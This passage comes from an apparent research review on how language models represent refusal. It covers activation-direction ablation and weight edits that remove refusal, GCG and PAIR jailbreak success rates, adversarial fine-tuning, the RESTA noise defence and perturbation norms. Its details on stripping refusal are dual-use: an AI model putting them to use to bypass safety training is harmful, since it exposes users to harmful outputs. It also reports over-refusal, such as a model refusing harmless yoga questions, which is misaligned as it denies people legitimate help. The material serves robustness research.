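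The main test used random noise, as the training did, so it doesn't show that the models would resist directed perturbations. There is reason to doubt that they would, because in image experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise did almost nothing to protect a classifier from directed changes of the same size. The maths and common-sense questions also can't measure over-refusal, which has been the main drawback of other adversarial training.

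### Why direction matters so much

A discovery about how models represent refusal helps explain why a small directed push can do more than much larger noise. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its activations just before it began to answer, and computed

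r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions).

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then used separate instructions to choose the vector that best controlled refusal. Adding r to the activations at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. To remove the direction, they replaced every activation x with

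x − r̂(r̂ · x),

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The models then stopped refusing most harmful requests.

Editing the weights so that no layer could write in the refusal direction had the same effect. Without its standard system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests. With the system prompt, the rate was only 22.6%. The refusal direction is therefore very important, but a model's instructions can still make a large difference when it is removed.

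Suppose that an activation with 4,096 dimensions has to move a certain distance against the refusal direction before the model complies. A directed push of that length is enough. Random noise typically moves the activation along the refusal direction by only 1/64 of the noise's length, and half the time it moves it towards refusal. Noise 32 times as long as the directed push would cross the boundary about 2% of the time, and noise 64 times as long about 16% of the time. In this simple model, the chance of crossing never exceeds 50%, however long the noise is.

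By the same arithmetic, noise as long as the activation would typically move it along the refusal direction by only 1.6% of its length. That is about a quarter of the 6% directed push that Jiang and colleagues used, so the high success rates of Gu and colleagues probably have another cause. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding it makes the total about 1.41 times as long. Most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before using it, which would shrink the original signal to about 71% of its strength. Noise this large weakens everything the activation represents, including refusal. If this explanation is right, success under large noise is evidence that refusal is fragile when the model's processing degrades, which is a different weakness from being close to compliance in one direction.

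Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. Later work suggests that refusal can involve several directions or a whole region of activation space, as Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*.

### How adversarial fine-tuning changes the refusal direction

Lan and colleagues found no sign that adversarial training makes models robust by spreading refusal over many directions, which would force an attacker to push in all of them at once. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B with R2D2, the method based on GCG text attacks, and another with ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. At several points in training, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without much changing the model's answers to safe prompts.

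| R2D2 training step | Success of reused GCG attacks | Success of new GCG attacks | Safe prompts refused | Layer of the best direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 0 |

The best direction moved from a late layer to the first one, but a single direction still accounted for at least 95% of the measured difference between harmful and safe prompts. Lan and colleagues excluded from the ranking any direction whose removal changed answers to safe prompts too much, so the late layers may still have separated the two kinds of prompt even though the best direction was no longer there.

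The amount of rotation didn't explain robustness either. By step 500, the refusal-related directions had turned by up to 43 degrees under R2D2 and 53 degrees under ordinary fine-tuning, yet the reused attacks succeeded on 25% of requests to the R2D2 model and 58% of requests to the other. A large change in a model's internal geometry therefore doesn't show that its safety training has become stronger.

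The early R2D2 models resisted every attack because they refused everything. At step 50, none of their answers to 60 harmless prompts was even partly helpful. By step 500, a quarter of the answers were clearly helpful, but new attacks succeeded on most harmful requests.

Removing the main directions from the step-500 model made it refuse more, the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues observed. The success rate of reused attacks fell from 25% to zero, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 22.8% to 96.8%. A perturbation that weakens refusal in one model can evidently strengthen it in another, so researchers measuring distance along the refusal direction have to find that direction again after each round of training and check what moving along it does. Lan and colleagues studied only one base model and one training run of each kind. Nobody appears to have done the same analysis for models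 trained on perturbed embeddings.

### Noise as a defence

Random noise can also protect a model, because many text attacks are fragile. A GCG suffix depends on an exact combination of tokens found through a long search, so a small disturbance can stop it from working. The same disturbance is less likely to change the meaning of the request.

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, built a defence called RESTA on this idea:

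1. Make ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and add different random noise to the user's part of each.
2. Let the model choose the next token for each copy, and take the most common choice.
3. Add that token to all the copies and repeat for the first 20 tokens of the answer.
4. Generate the rest of the answer from the original embeddings, without noise.

Protecting only the opening saves computation, and it is often enough because a model that begins with a refusal usually continues with one.

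For Vicuna 13B, RESTA cut GCG's success rate from 94% to 9%, or to 2% with stronger noise. The model's score for answer quality fell from 61.5% to 57.7% with the weaker noise and 50.3% with the stronger. Its score on a test of following precise instructions fell more, from 47% to 31.4% and 27.5% respectively. PAIR still succeeded 30.4% of the time against the stronger noise, down from 84.1%. Noise disrupts PAIR less than GCG because PAIR's fluent rewrites don't depend on an exact combination of tokens.

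Hase and colleagues used attack prompts that other researchers had prepared against undefended models. An attacker who knew about the noise could search for a suffix that works despite it, so these success rates probably underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

When Saglam and Kalogerias tested RESTA on Llama 3.1 8B, flagged answers to direct HarmBench requests rose from 17 to 25 out of 400. The increase is small enough to be chance, but it would be expected if noise also weakens refusals. A direct request contains no attack that noise could disrupt, so noise can affect safety only by weakening the refusal. Whether noise helps or harms safety therefore depends on whether it disrupts the attack more than it weakens the refusal.

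### Which sizes can be compared?

Comparisons of perturbation size are most reliable between requests to the same model, with the same layer, norm and search method. If the model stops refusing one request at half the distance needed for another, its refusal of the first is less stable against that kind of perturbation. Sizes can also be compared before and after training, provided that the training hasn't changed the scale of the activations. Circuit breakers, for example, can make activation vectors much longer, so a perturbation of fixed length becomes relatively smaller.

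The raw lengths of perturbations are not comparable between models. In the usual design, each layer rescales its input before using it, so if a model has separate matrices for reading and writing tokens, a developer could double its embeddings and everything the layers add to them without changing its answers to any text. Every successful perturbation would then have to be twice as long, although the model would be no safer.

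Gu and colleagues saw this problem in practice when they left out their rescaling step and added the same kind of noise to every model. Perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from 4.0 to 6.5 for the safety-trained Qwen 2.5 7B and from 886 to more than 623,000 for the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B. With rescaling, Llama's perplexity was 702.

Dividing a perturbation's length by the length of the embedding or activation corrects for differences in scale between models. For directed perturbations, this allows a reasonable comparison if the searches are equally good. Random noise needs a further correction, because its effect along any one direction shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. At the same relative length, noise typically moves a 1,152-dimensional embedding like Gemma 3 1B's about twice as far along a given direction as a 5,120-dimensional one like Qwen3 14B's,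 so the larger model could look more robust for that reason alone.

Relative length can still be misleading in comparisons between layers. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations are 10% of an activation's length apart at one layer and 40% apart at another. A 6% push along the line between them would cover 60% of the gap at the first layer but only 15% at the second. This gap is the length of the vector r that Arditi and colleagues compute, so that length is a more meaningful unit for pushes along the refusal direction. It is less useful for pushes in other directions, and it depends on the prompts used to compute the averages.

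Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. In 4,096 dimensions, changing one coordinate by 0.05 gives a perturbation whose L2 and L∞ norms are both 0.05. Changing every coordinate by 0.001 instead gives a larger L2 norm, 0.064, but a smaller L∞ norm, 0.001.

A similar reversal occurs in the RESTA experiments. Hase and colleagues tried ordinary noise in all directions and noise along each embedding's own direction, which only lengthened, shortened or reversed the embedding. GCG's success rate fell from near its original level to near zero as they raised the standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.04 for the first kind and from 0.2 to 1.2 for the second. The second kind's standard deviations were 20 to 30 times as large, but the noise itself was typically less than half as long. This is because the first kind's standard deviation applies to each of Vicuna's 5,120 coordinates, which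 gives that noise a typical length of 0.7 to 2.9, compared with 0.2 to 1.2 for the second kind.

Some conclusions carry over from one norm to another. In 4,096 dimensions, any perturbation with an L∞ norm of at most 0.05 has an L2 norm of at most 3.2, so a proof that a model resists every perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 3.2 also covers every perturbation with an L∞ norm of up to 0.05.
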